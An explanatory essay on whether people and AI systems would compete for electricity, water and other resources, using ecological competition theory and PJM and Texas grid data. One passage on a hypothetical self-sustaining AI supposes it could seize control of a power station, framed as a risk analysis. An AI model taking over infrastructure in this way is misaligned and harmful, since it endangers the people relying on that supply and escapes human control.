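# Which resources people and advanced AI would compete for

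## What competitive exclusion requires, and what people and computers each need

According to the competitive exclusion principle in ecology, when the same resource limits two populations and conditions hold steady for long enough, the population that can persist on less of it eventually displaces the other. A resource is limiting if a larger supply would let a population grow or survive better. A resource can be necessary without being limiting: every mammal on a prairie needs oxygen, but extra oxygen would not produce more bison, and no prairie mammal loses out to another over air.

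The computers that run AI systems use electricity, water, land and metals, which people also use. Whether AI could competitively exclude people depends on the resource and on the kind of AI. Today's systems are human-run AI, meaning that people own the hardware, supply the power and decide where to deploy the systems. A self-sustaining AI would obtain, maintain and expand its own hardware and energy without people. No such system exists in 2026. Ecological theory applies very differently to these two kinds of AI.

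### Gause's tubes and Hardin's principle

The best-known demonstration comes from G. F. Gause, a Soviet biologist who worked with Paramecium, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. As Gause reported in *The Struggle for Existence* in 1934, he put 20 individuals of one species, P. aurelia, and 20 of a larger one, P. caudatum, into a tube with 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution. He fed them bacteria that could not multiply in that solution, so he alone controlled the food supply. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge to settle the animals, then replaced the liquid above them with a fresh ration. Every other day he rinsed the animals to stop waste from building up. He ran 21 tubes for 25 days, some with one species and some with two.

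When grown alone, each species multiplied and then levelled off. When grown together, both multiplied for about eight days, until their combined volume reached the most that the daily ration could support. P. caudatum then shrank and P. aurelia took its place. Gause repeated the pairing in a better-controlled medium and got the same outcome. He also checked that food was limiting the populations. The most direct test of a limiting resource is to supply more of it and see whether the population grows. When Gause doubled the bacteria, the volume of P. caudatum living alone rose from 64 to 137 of his units, and that of P. aurelia from 105 to 195.

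Each day Gause removed a tenth of the culture, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. Both species grew back, but P. aurelia grew back faster, so it made up its own losses, took some of the food that would have gone to P. caudatum, and over time displaced it. Neither species attacked the other. Ecologists call this kind of competition exploitation, which means harming a competitor by using up what it needs. The other kind is interference, which means harming a competitor directly or blocking its access to what it needs.

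P. aurelia's advantage depended on the conditions. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that the bacterium he had chosen as food gave off wastes that held P. caudatum back. Without that bacterium, P. caudatum multiplied faster, and P. aurelia's only remaining advantage was its greater tolerance of waste. The losing species also had nowhere else to live in the tube. Gause pointed out that natural habitats contain many niches and that each of two competing species may have the advantage in some of them, so close relatives can live side by side.

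He never stated a general law. A generation later, the American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the principle its familiar wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960): "Complete competitors cannot coexist." Hardin argued that if two populations do not interbreed, make their living in exactly the same way, and occupy the same territory, and one multiplies at least slightly faster, the slower one will die out. He thought that one would always multiply faster in practice, because no two processes in the real world are precisely equal.

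His illustration is a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, from each in proportion to his balance. This ceiling represents the finite wealth of an environment. The second depositor eventually ends up with everything, however small the difference in rates. A short calculation shows that if the two start with equal balances, the second needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent of the money. The bank would have to keep its rates fixed throughout, and the poorer depositor could have no account elsewhere. In ecological terms, exclusion requires a shared limiting resource, a stable environment, enough time and no separate refuge.

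Hardin denied that observation alone could refute the principle. If two similar species continue to live together, ecologists conclude that they have missed some difference between them, and look again. He compared this with Newton's first law, which also cannot be tested in isolation because no body is ever free of outside forces. Cole (1960), replying in *Science* the same year in *Competitive Exclusion*, saw little justification for the principle as usually formulated and warned that such a maxim could lead biologists to neglect important evidence. The warning applies to any use of the principle outside biology. It is safer to treat exclusion as a conditional statement and check each condition than to treat it as a forecast.

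### The lowest level a population can live on

"Persisting on less" has an exact meaning. Let R be the amount of a resource that is available. Let r be the rate at which each member of a population multiplies when the resource is unlimited, K the level of the resource at which it multiplies at half that rate, and m the rate at which members die. The population's growth rate per head is then

growth = r × R / (K + R) − m

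The first term rises steeply while the resource is scarce and flattens out when it is plentiful, because an animal can only eat so fast. The equation is the starting point for the theory of the American ecologist David Tilman, and *Tilman Resource Competition Model*, a documentation page for simulation software, sets it out in this form. The population just holds its own when growth is zero:

r × R = m × (K + R)

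R × (r − m) = K × m

R* = K × m / (r − m)

R* (read "R star") is the lowest level of the resource at which the population can maintain itself. The formula applies only if r is larger than m, since otherwise the population dies out however much of the resource is available. The textbook chapter *Competition* derives the same quantity using different symbols and also concludes that the species that depletes the resource furthest outcompetes the rest.

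Suppose two populations each lose a quarter of their members per day, so m = 0.25. Population A has r = 1.0 and K = 2, so its R* is 2 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.67. Population B has a lower maximum growth rate, r = 0.6, but needs less of the resource to reach half that rate, with K = 0.5. Its R* is 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.35, or 0.36.

When the resource is abundant, A grows at up to 0.75 per day and B at no more than 0.35. A grows faster than B as long as the resource level is above 1.75, but both populations consume the resource, so the level falls. If A lives alone, it draws the resource down to 0.67. B can still grow at that level, so a few individuals of B will multiply and pull it down further, to 0.36. There, A's deaths exceed its births by about 10 percent of the population a day, so its numbers halve roughly every week until B has excluded it.

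Data centres have multiplied quickly while investors could find power, chips and sites for them. Fast growth under those conditions is weak evidence about whether people or computers would last longer if a resource became scarce.

### Two limiting resources

The outcome changes once a second resource can limit growth. Suppose that A and B both need a second nutrient, with an R* of 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B, and that each population's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcer relative to its need. A can persist on less of the second nutrient, and B on less of the first. Both populations can hold steady when the first nutrient is at 0.67 and the second at 0.50. At those levels, the first nutrient limits only A and the second limits only B.

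Whether they stay there depends on what each consumes. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, give roughly three geometric conditions for stable coexistence, paraphrased here. First, some combination of resource levels must exist at which neither population grows or shrinks. Second, each population must consume relatively more of the resource that matters more to its own growth. Third, the supply of the two resources must fall between the two populations' patterns of consumption. The second condition contributes most to stability, because a population that becomes too numerous runs down the resource it is itself shortest of, which slows its own growth before it slows the other's.

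Coexistence depends on how fast each resource is supplied, which is easy to overlook. Suppose population A uses two units of the first nutrient for every unit of the second, and population B does the reverse. If both nutrients arrive at the same rate, they can support equal numbers of A and B. If the first arrives three times as fast as the second, only the second limits the two populations. A needs less of it, so B disappears. Two populations can therefore coexist for a long time until one resource becomes more plentiful and one of them dies out.

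In these models, the number of species that can coexist is at most the number of limiting resources. But Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, constructed a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources, and pointed out that earlier proofs of the limit had all assumed that growth rates rise linearly with resources. Tilman (1980) used a method from microeconomics to classify resources by how they combine to affect growth. An animal may eat more of one prey when another runs short, but a plant cannot make up for missing phosphorus with extra nitrogen.

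In ecology, a population's niche is the full set of conditions and resources it needs. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Eugene Odum's comparison of the niche to an organism's profession and the habitat to its address. Niche overlap is the degree to which two populations use the same resources, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical use). One simple way to calculate it is to take the smaller of the two populations' shares for each resource and add these up. If one bird gets 70 percent of its food from seeds and 30 percent from insects, and another gets 20 percent from seeds and 80 percent from insects, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. Overlap does not measure scarcity, so two birds with an overlap of 1 do not compete for food in a year when there are more seeds and insects than both can eat.

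Partitioning means coexisting by using different resources, places or times. In Gause's experiments, P. caudatum died out when kept with P. aurelia, which also fed mainly on floating bacteria, but survived alongside P. bursaria, which fed mainly on yeast. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows the two outcomes side by side.

### How often competition alone removes a species

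Exclusion is much harder to find outside the laboratory. The standard puzzle is phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas. Tens of species live in the same water, though they all need light, carbon dioxide and much the same minerals. In summer the water is so poor in nutrients that competition ought to be severe, and one species should exclude the others. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why so many coexist.

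Hutchinson's main answer was that the outcome depends on how long one species takes to replace another, compared with how long the environment takes to change significantly, for instance from one season to the next. If replacement is much quicker, exclusion runs to completion, as with laboratory animals under constant conditions. If the two times are similar, as for algae that reproduce within days or weeks, conditions change before one species has replaced the other. If replacement is much slower, as for birds and mammals that live several years, exclusion can still occur, but the winner has to cope with the full range of changes. Hutchinson did not think this was a complete explanation, because sediments in one Connecticut pond contain the same few dominant diatoms, algae with glassy shells, over very long periods, which does not look like a sequence of accidents. He added other mechanisms,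 including predators that keep one competitor's numbers down and algae that live on vitamins released by other algae.

Physical hardship can have a similar effect. *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) reports that severe conditions in the Arctic often override competition, and related plants with extremely similar requirements grow together.

Biological invasions are closer to a natural experiment, since people have carried thousands of species to places where similar ones already lived. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, found many well-documented extinctions from introduced predators and diseases, above all on islands and in lakes, but surprisingly few that anyone could attribute to competition from a newcomer. He suggested that competition may simply take longer to drive a species extinct, or that invaders may be more dangerous as predators and pathogens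 than as competitors for food. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are Invasive Species a Major Cause of Extinctions?*, questioned how much of the damage came from invaders at all, since habitat loss usually happened in the same places at the same time. Clavero and García-Berthou replied in 2005 that, among extinct animals with a recorded cause, just over half had an invasive species listed as one of the causes. Their count supports the view that invaders are an important cause of extinction, but it is weak evidence about competition because it includes every way an invader can do harm.

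Even the classic field cases of competitive exclusion are open to doubt. *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure* reviews three reputed examples, including the replacement of red squirrels by grey ones. It judges competition an unlikely explanation for each and recommends critically re-examining all the others.

Davis's first reading deserves some weight, because slow extinctions are hard to detect in records that cover a few centuries. Still, the evidence gives no reason to expect competition to be the quickest way for one population to eliminate another. Predation, disease and habitat loss are far better documented as causes of extinction. Arguments from ecology to AI should therefore give direct harm and changes to the environment at least as much attention as competition for a resource.

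### What a body needs and what a data centre needs

A human body runs on about 100 watts, or roughly 2,100 kilocalories of food a day. A data centre, a building full of computers, runs on electricity. The other needs of people and computers differ too.

| | A person | A data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 100 W, as food | Electricity, around the clock |
| Water | Fresh water to drink, wash and grow food | Only for some methods of cooling |
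| Air | Oxygen to breathe | At most a means of carrying heat away |
| Temperature | A body close to 37 °C | Chips cool enough to work, and somewhere to put the heat |
| Space | Housing, and much more land for farming | A building, and land for its power supply |
| Repair and replacement | The body rebuilds itself from food | New chips and equipment from factories |

"Somewhere to put the heat" belongs in a list of resources because a limited capacity to absorb waste can restrict growth just as a limited supply of food can. In Gause's experiments, yeast stopped growing before it had used up its food, because alcohol, its own waste product, had reached about 1.5 percent. Two species of yeast in one test tube were in effect competing for room to discharge alcohol.

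The needs of people and computers can be compared in units of power. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need about 800 gigawatts from food. The world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That is around 7 percent of the power human bodies use.

The comparison gives only a sense of size. The 800 gigawatts include only the energy in the food people need to eat, and crops take in far more sunlight than they store. The 55 gigawatts are electricity, and power stations that burn fuel lose much of its energy as waste heat. Food and electricity also can't replace each other as energy sources for people and servers. If people needed only food, air and drinking water, the overlap between the two niches would be small.

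But people use energy in many other ways. Hamilton compared human energy use with that of other mammals and found that bodily consumption is about normal for an animal of our size, in industrial societies as among hunter-gatherers. The difference lies in energy use outside the body, for heating, transport, industry and everything else. Across countries this averaged about 3,600 watts per person in 2014, from 200 watts in South Sudan to 9,500 in the United States and 26,000 in Qatar. (The average counts countries and not people, so multiplying it by the world's population would give too high a total.)

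The needs of people and computers overlap in the energy people use outside their bodies. An American uses nearly a hundred times as much energy outside the body as inside it, and much of that comes from the same power stations and grids that serve data centres. Food also depends on industrial energy, because modern farming relies on fertiliser factories, pumps, tractors and cold stores, so an energy shortage can cause a food shortage. People in South Sudan, with 200 watts each, have little industrial energy use to give up, and their needs overlap little with those of computers.

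### Human-run and self-sustaining AI

The principle concerns populations that maintain themselves. Paramecium eat bacteria and reproduce, so their numbers rise and fall with their food supply. Data centres use electricity but don't reproduce. Companies decide whether to build more of them, based on expected revenue, interest rates and permits as well as the price of power. They won't build without customers, even if electricity is abundant, and they may pay a great deal to keep machines running when electricity is scarce if demand is high. For human-run AI, r and m are therefore business decisions, and R* has no fixed value.

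A second reason the principle fits human-run AI poorly is that the AI is not a separate consumer. When a data centre and a town need the same power, the data centre's owners and customers compete with the town's residents, mostly through prices. Some of these people can lose badly.

Human-run AI also depends on the people it would have to displace. Hutchinson described a closely similar dependence in one of his explanations for the variety of plankton. An efficient alga that needs vitamins from a less efficient one cannot drive it out without losing its own supply, so the two settle into a mixed population. As long as people mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines, AI could not keep running without them.

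A self-sustaining AI, by contrast, would have both an m, the rate at which its hardware wears out, and an r, the maximum rate at which it could build replacements. If, for illustration, it could add half its own stock of machines in a year of unlimited energy, r would be 0.5. If the machines last five years on average, m is 0.2 and R* is two thirds of K. If they last ten years, m is 0.1 and R* drops to a quarter of K, so the system could persist on well under half the energy supply it would need with the shorter-lived machines. Nobody knows the real values. The example only shows that, for a system of this kind, there is an answer in principle to which competitor can live on less.

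R* would still cover only part of the danger, because it describes only exploitation. A system able to look after itself might also be able to interfere, for example by taking control of a power station. Judging by past biological invasions, interference would probably be the more serious concern.

### Four questions to ask of any resource

The conditions for exclusion translate into four questions, which apply to electricity and land as well as to less tangible resources such as human attention.

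- Do both need it? Oxygen fails at once, because computers do not breathe. Electricity passes.
- Does it limit both? A necessity in ample supply causes no competition, however much each side uses. Gause's test applies: would more of it allow either side to grow or live better?
- Does one side's use reduce the other's supply? Hardin required that competitors share a territory. Water that a data centre evaporates in one river basin does not come out of the taps in another, whereas metals trade on a world market and have something closer to a single supply.
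- Is there a substitute? A user who can meet the same need in another way can give up the contested resource.

With human-run AI, "both" means people who want the resource for computing and people who want it for something else. With self-sustaining AI, it would mean people and machines. In that case, a "yes" to the first three questions and a "no" to the fourth would come close to meeting Hardin's conditions.

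The fourth question usually has a qualified answer, because a substitute tends to require more of some other resource. For instance, an operator can cool servers without evaporating water, but this often takes more electricity, which shifts the competition from water to electricity.

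## Electricity: data centres and households on the same grid

Data centres and households compete for electricity only where they share a grid, so world totals are a poor guide to how hard they compete in any one place. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and about 485 in 2025, still under 2 percent. It projects about 945 to 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, just under 3 percent, which implies growth of about 14 percent a year from 2025.

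On some grids the share is far higher. PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM expects its summer peak to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030 and 222 in 2036. It attributes about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth it expects between 2024 and 2030 to data centres.

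### How an auction turns a forecast into a bill

Power stations sell energy, the kilowatt-hours that people use. In PJM they also sell capacity, a promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys capacity at auction, normally about three years ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains the procedure, which can be summarised in five steps.

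1. PJM forecasts peak demand for the delivery year, which runs from June to May. Local utilities report the data centres they expect to connect, and most data-centre demand enters the forecast this way.
2. PJM adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. It simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and plant failures to find the reserve at which supply would fall short about once in ten years. For 2028/29 the answer was 20 percent above peak demand.
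3. PJM draws up a demand curve, which fixes what it will pay for each quantity. Under the current curve it pays the maximum price if it can get only 99 percent of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent.
4. Plant owners make offers, and PJM accepts them from the cheapest upwards until they meet the curve. Every accepted plant receives the same price, however little its owner asked for.
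5. PJM charges the companies that supply homes and businesses according to their customers' share of peak demand. Those companies pass the charge on.

The curve is steep, rising from a price of zero to the maximum over 7 percent of the requirement, or about 11 gigawatts. If utilities report more data centres and no new power stations open, the price rises quickly, and it applies to the whole fleet of power stations.

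Customers also pay for data centres that do not yet exist. In summer 2025, large new loads were 14 percent above forecast in northern Illinois and 12 percent above in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion, but in three other utility areas the expected loads never appeared. PJM has since tightened its rules and now counts a large project as firm demand only if it has committed money and has a contract for service, construction or supply.

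### What the auctions have cost

The table gives prices in dollars per megawatt per day, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column is based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Delivery year | Clearing price | Value of cleared capacity | Share due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
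| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (at the cap) | $16.1 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (at the cap) | $16.4 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (at the cap) | $16.4 billion | 38% |

The monitor estimates the effect of data centres by comparing each auction's actual result with the result it would have had without their load. For 2026/27, data centres raised the total by 82.1 percent, so they account for 45 percent of it. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that the monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's costs to data centres. Over the last four auctions, data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total.

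In the 2026/27 auction, data-centre demand raised the cost by 82.1 percent but the quantity of capacity by only 0.7 percent. Nearly all the extra money went to the owners of power stations that PJM would have had anyway. Households still got the same electricity, but they paid more for it.

Households pay only part of the $6.3 billion. Data centres pay some of the increase through their own share of peak demand. Some suppliers also own power stations or hold long-term contracts, so not all their customers pay the auction price.

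A price cap, which grew out of a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, has applied since the 2026/27 auction, so the falling share in the table does not mean that the pressure has eased. Without the cap, according to the monitor, data centres would have raised the cost of the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions by about 280 percent each, compared with 174 percent in 2025/26. The monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion across those two auctions, as reported by Utility Dive, while the governor's office estimates about $18 billion. In April 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, extended the cap to 2029/30.

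The effect on a household depends on how much electricity it uses at peak times. For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of the peak, capacity costs about $32 a year at $28.92 per megawatt per day and about $356 a year at $325, a difference of $27 a month. New Jersey started from a higher price than most of PJM, about $53, because congested power lines limited imports. Average bills there rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of the auctions. Across PJM, capacity rose from 6.5 percent of the wholesale cost of power in 2024 to 15.8 percent in 2025. Utility Dive quotes an estimate by Peter Cavan of Unison Energy that a 10-megawatt industrial customer paid around $6,000 a month for capacity in 2024 and will pay roughly $70,000 in 2028.

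Even at these prices, the latest auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement. New power stations and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 megawatts. PJM points out that such a shortfall does not necessarily lead to blackouts, but it leaves a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of 20. PJM calculated that without the cap, the price would have risen to $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost by $13.3 billion, but the auction would have secured only 77 megawatts more. This shows that higher prices add almost no capacity in the short run. The calculation reused the offers that owners had actually made, so it cannot show what they would build if they expected high prices for many years.

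### What an AI operator can afford to pay

How much a data-centre operator can pay for electricity depends on what an hour of computing earns. A common AI accelerator, the Nvidia H100, draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the server, the network and the cooling, the figure is roughly 1.4 kilowatts. Rents vary with the contract and change from month to month, so take $2 an hour as a round figure. For a machine that the operator already owns, the highest affordable price of electricity is then

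$2.00 per hour ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = $1.43 per kilowatt-hour

American households pay about 18 cents a kilowatt-hour on average, so the operator could pay nearly eight times as much before it made sense to switch the machine off. A typical American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,900 at 18 cents and about $15,000 at $1.43.

A company deciding whether to buy new machines can pay less for electricity than one that already owns them, because the rent must also repay the hardware. Suppose each accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the server, network and building. If the company repays this over five years at 10 percent interest and rents the machine out 80 percent of the time, the hardware costs $1.51 per rented hour. That leaves 49 cents of the $2 rent for electricity, or 35 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is still about twice the household tariff,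 though wages and other costs would reduce it.

The result depends heavily on the rent. At $1.50 an hour, new machines would lose money even with free electricity, while the owner of existing machines could still pay $1.07 per kilowatt-hour. A fall in AI rents would therefore stop new construction long before it shut down data centres already running.

In an auction with no cap and no electricity set aside for homes, data centre operators with machines already installed could outbid most households for most of what those households use, but not all of it. A household values the electricity that runs its refrigerator or heating far more than the rest. Many people would pay more than $1.43 for those few kilowatt-hours if they had the money, so poorer households would lose out first.

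Capacity charges do little to discourage AI operators. At $325 per megawatt per day, a kilowatt of capacity costs $119 a year. For a machine that runs around the clock, this is spread over 8,760 hours and adds 1.4 cents to each kilowatt-hour, about 1 percent of what the operator can afford. A household with 3 kilowatts of peak demand pays $356 a year. Spread over 10,500 kilowatt-hours, this adds 3.4 cents to each, because so much of the household's consumption falls at peak times.

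All of this concerns AI run by humans. A self-sustaining AI might not need customers, in which case its R* for electricity would matter instead of these price limits.

### When large customers lower other people's bills

Large new customers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's spending, such as on power lines, hardly changes with the amount of electricity it delivers. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and delivers 10 terawatt-hours, so its fixed cost is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre adds 2 terawatt-hours of demand. If the utility needs no new equipment to serve it, the fixed cost falls to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it needs $200 million a year of new lines and plant, the fixed cost rises to 6.7 cents. The break-even point is $120 million a year, or 6 cents for each new kilowatt-hour. Other customers gain only if the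 data centre costs less to serve per kilowatt-hour than they do.

Two studies provide evidence for this effect. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2025) compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in states where electricity use grew. In a 2025 study that Amazon commissioned, the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics compared what individual Amazon data centres paid their utilities with what it cost to serve them, and found that the payments generally covered or exceeded the cost.

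These findings are compatible with the monitor's. The comparison of states ends in 2024, and PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. For most of the period the comparison covers, many grids had spare capacity, so new customers helped to pay for existing equipment. In PJM today, supply cannot grow quickly, so new demand raises the price of all the capacity that existing customers already use. Comparing one data centre's payments with the cost of serving it can easily miss that effect, because the extra cost appears on other people's bills.

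The effect on households also depends on state regulation. In New Jersey, independent companies own the power stations and customers are exposed to the auction price. In states where utilities own their power stations and charge customers the cost of running and financing them, a new customer does not raise the payment to every old plant in the same way. The larger danger there is that a utility builds for a data centre that closes or never opens, leaving other customers to pay the debt.

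Average prices can also mislead, because a state's average can fall without any household paying less. Suppose half of a state's electricity goes to homes at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and half to industry at 8 cents, an average of 13 cents. If industrial sales double and both rates stay the same, the average falls to about 11.3 cents.

Spreading fixed costs is therefore the better guide to the effect on households where a grid has spare capacity and the new customer pays for whatever must be built. The monitor's method comes closer where capacity is short and everyone pays the same auction price, as is now the case in most of PJM.

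### What is scarce, and for how long

The main bottleneck is the time it takes to build and connect power stations. Lahvis and colleagues attribute the delay to turbines, permits, grid connections and investors' doubts. Fuel can run short temporarily, as it did for some gas-fired plants in the storm of December 2022, but gas supply does not explain why so few new plants are opening.

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Orders stood at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70. Gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost roughly $1,100 to $1,400 per kilowatt of capacity, but by early 2026 some estimates for new plants had reached $3,000. A plant that once took 40 to 54 months from order to operation may now take 60 or more. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, lines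 and users, can also take two years or more to arrive.

Permits and grid connections add to the wait. Before a power station can join the grid, PJM studies whether the lines can carry its output. Murphy and Silverman, cited in the New Jersey report, found that new gas projects took 7.4 years on average from application to connection agreement. Planning and permits for a conventional plant can alone take three and a half years or longer. A data centre can open within two or three years of the first plans, so demand can rise well before new supply is ready.

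Approved projects do not always get built either. PJM (2025) counted more than 46 gigawatts of approved projects that developers had not built as of July 2025, and named permits, supply chains and project finances as obstacles. That is nearly seven times the shortfall in the latest auction, although solar and wind farms in particular supply much less than their rated output at peak times. In 2026, PJM's reformed application process attracted 811 projects totalling about 220 gigawatts.

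Investors have reasons not to build new power stations. A station needs decades of income, but an auction fixes the price for only one year. If the forecast data centres are not built, or competitors build too much, prices could collapse. Turbine makers are expanding cautiously because earlier booms left them with idle factories. Very high prices are supposed to attract new plants, but developers know that such prices also make politicians likely to impose a cap. PJM calls this a "credibility trap". High prices are also an expensive way to attract new plants, because existing plants receive them too. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that only 7 percent of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would go to new supply.

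The shortage reflects a delay in building, not a permanent physical limit. Factories can make more turbines and transformers, regulators can process applications faster, and developers can build more solar farms if they find land. But the delay could last a long time if demand keeps growing faster than supply. PJM expects its shortfall to reach 50 to 60 gigawatts over the next decade unless something changes. If AI companies cut their plans, the shortage could become a surplus, and households might be paying for plants that nobody needs. Whether the shortage lasts depends at least as much on future demand for AI as on the supply of energy.

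### The Texas pause

Data centres waiting to connect to the grid in Texas have requested more than four times the state's record demand for power. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid covering most of the state, and the state's utility commission to audit all data-centre projects seeking a connection, and to connect no new ones until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had applied for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres. Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) reports that the queue contains more than 1,800 projects and that the state's record demand, set on 22 July, is 91 gigawatts.

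Data centres account for about 427 gigawatts of these requests, nearly eight times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. Developers will not build most of this capacity. Some apply for several sites but intend to use only one, and others have no financing. Such requests still do harm, because planners cannot tell which power lines the state will need, and other customers may pay for lines it does not need.

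The audit covers each project's finances, ownership, expected use of power and water, on-site generation and effects on neighbours. ERCOT has postponed Batch Zero, a study to determine how much power it could allocate to each project in a first group. The order may not cover projects that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT, or those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* criticises the order for not specifying an end date or what a project must do to pass.

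In mid-August, policy watchers doubted that the audit would do much to slow construction (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). By 17 August, Texas planned to audit up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). The pause gives existing customers time but sets aside no electricity for them. Its lasting effect depends on the conditions Texas sets for connecting projects afterwards.

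### Other ways to divide the supply

Many US states are introducing separate tariffs for very large customers. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above a certain size must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many applicants were not serious. Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments for Dominion's largest customers, with 14-year contracts, starting in 2027. New Jersey passed a law on data-centre costs in 2026.

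Tariffs of this kind protect other customers from paying for lines and plants that a data centre abandons, but they do not stop data centres from raising the price in a regional auction. PJM therefore wants to buy new capacity separately. In its backstop procurement, new power stations would receive a fixed price for 15 years, and areas with the fastest-growing demand would pay most of the cost. PJM filed the plan with FERC at the start of August 2026, aiming to buy 6.8 gigawatts in the autumn and announce the results in December. Howland (2026) notes in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that the plan's success depends on the states. In a state without its own rule for charging data centres, PJM could spread the cost over all customers.

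The market monitor proposes a stricter separation. Utility Dive reports that data centres would leave the regular auction and buy capacity in a separate one, where only new power stations could make offers. Households would keep the existing plants at a price that data centres no longer influenced. In effect, this would create a reserved share, a quantity of a resource set aside for human use whatever others would pay. But AI companies would have to wait for the new plants to be built.

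PJM has also proposed that new data centres without their own new capacity could connect early if they accept that PJM will cut their supply first in a shortage. In ecological terms, this is partitioning by time. Capacity is short only during the hours of highest demand, so a data centre that can pause during those hours needs much less capacity.

Pausing may save an operator money. A kilowatt of capacity costs $119 a year at the capped price, and an operator renting out an accelerator for $2 an hour loses $1.43 in rent for every kilowatt-hour it does not use. If the rules exempted flexible users from the capacity charge, an operator could switch off for about 80 hours a year and still save money. At PJM's simulated price without the cap, the figure would be about 140 hours. Some operators would lose more than the rent because they have promised customers uninterrupted service, but training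 a model can often wait a few hours.

Other operators avoid the queue by building power stations next to their data centres. These sites put little strain on power lines, and those that never connect use none of the grid's capacity. But on-site gas plants need turbines from the same manufacturers as the plants that supply households, and often gas from the same pipelines. While turbine orders exceed what factories can make, an order for a data centre can make a utility wait longer for its own turbines. On-site generation reduces competition for electricity only to the extent that it adds power stations that nobody would otherwise have built.

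## Water for cooling

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Evaporating water removes this heat efficiently. In a cooling tower, warm water from the data centre trickles down through a stream of air. A small part of the water evaporates and carries heat away, as sweat does from skin, and the rest returns to the building to absorb more heat.

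At around 30 °C, it takes about 2.4 million joules to evaporate a litre of water. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the loss is

3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat

A site that draws 1 gigawatt gives off 24 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. If evaporation removed all of it, the site would lose

24 million × 1.5 = 36 million litres a day

Few sites lose that much, because many can cool themselves with outside air for much of the year. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the 2024 reports of twelve American operators in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. On-site losses ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers used. The five largest technology companies averaged 0.55 litres, and seven companies that rent out data-centre space averaged 0.65.

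### Withdrawn and consumed water

Withdrawn water is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a pipe, and consumed water is the part that is not returned, usually because it has evaporated. Data centres consume about 75 percent of what they withdraw, according to Han and colleagues, while homes consume only 5 to 15 percent, because most household water goes down the drain and through a treatment plant.

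Comparisons of water use depend on whether they count water withdrawn or water consumed. The gigawatt site would have to withdraw about 48 million litres a day to consume 36 million. An average American household withdraws about 1,100 litres a day, so the site would withdraw as much water as 44,000 households. If each household consumes 10 percent of what it withdraws, the site would consume as much water as 330,000 households.

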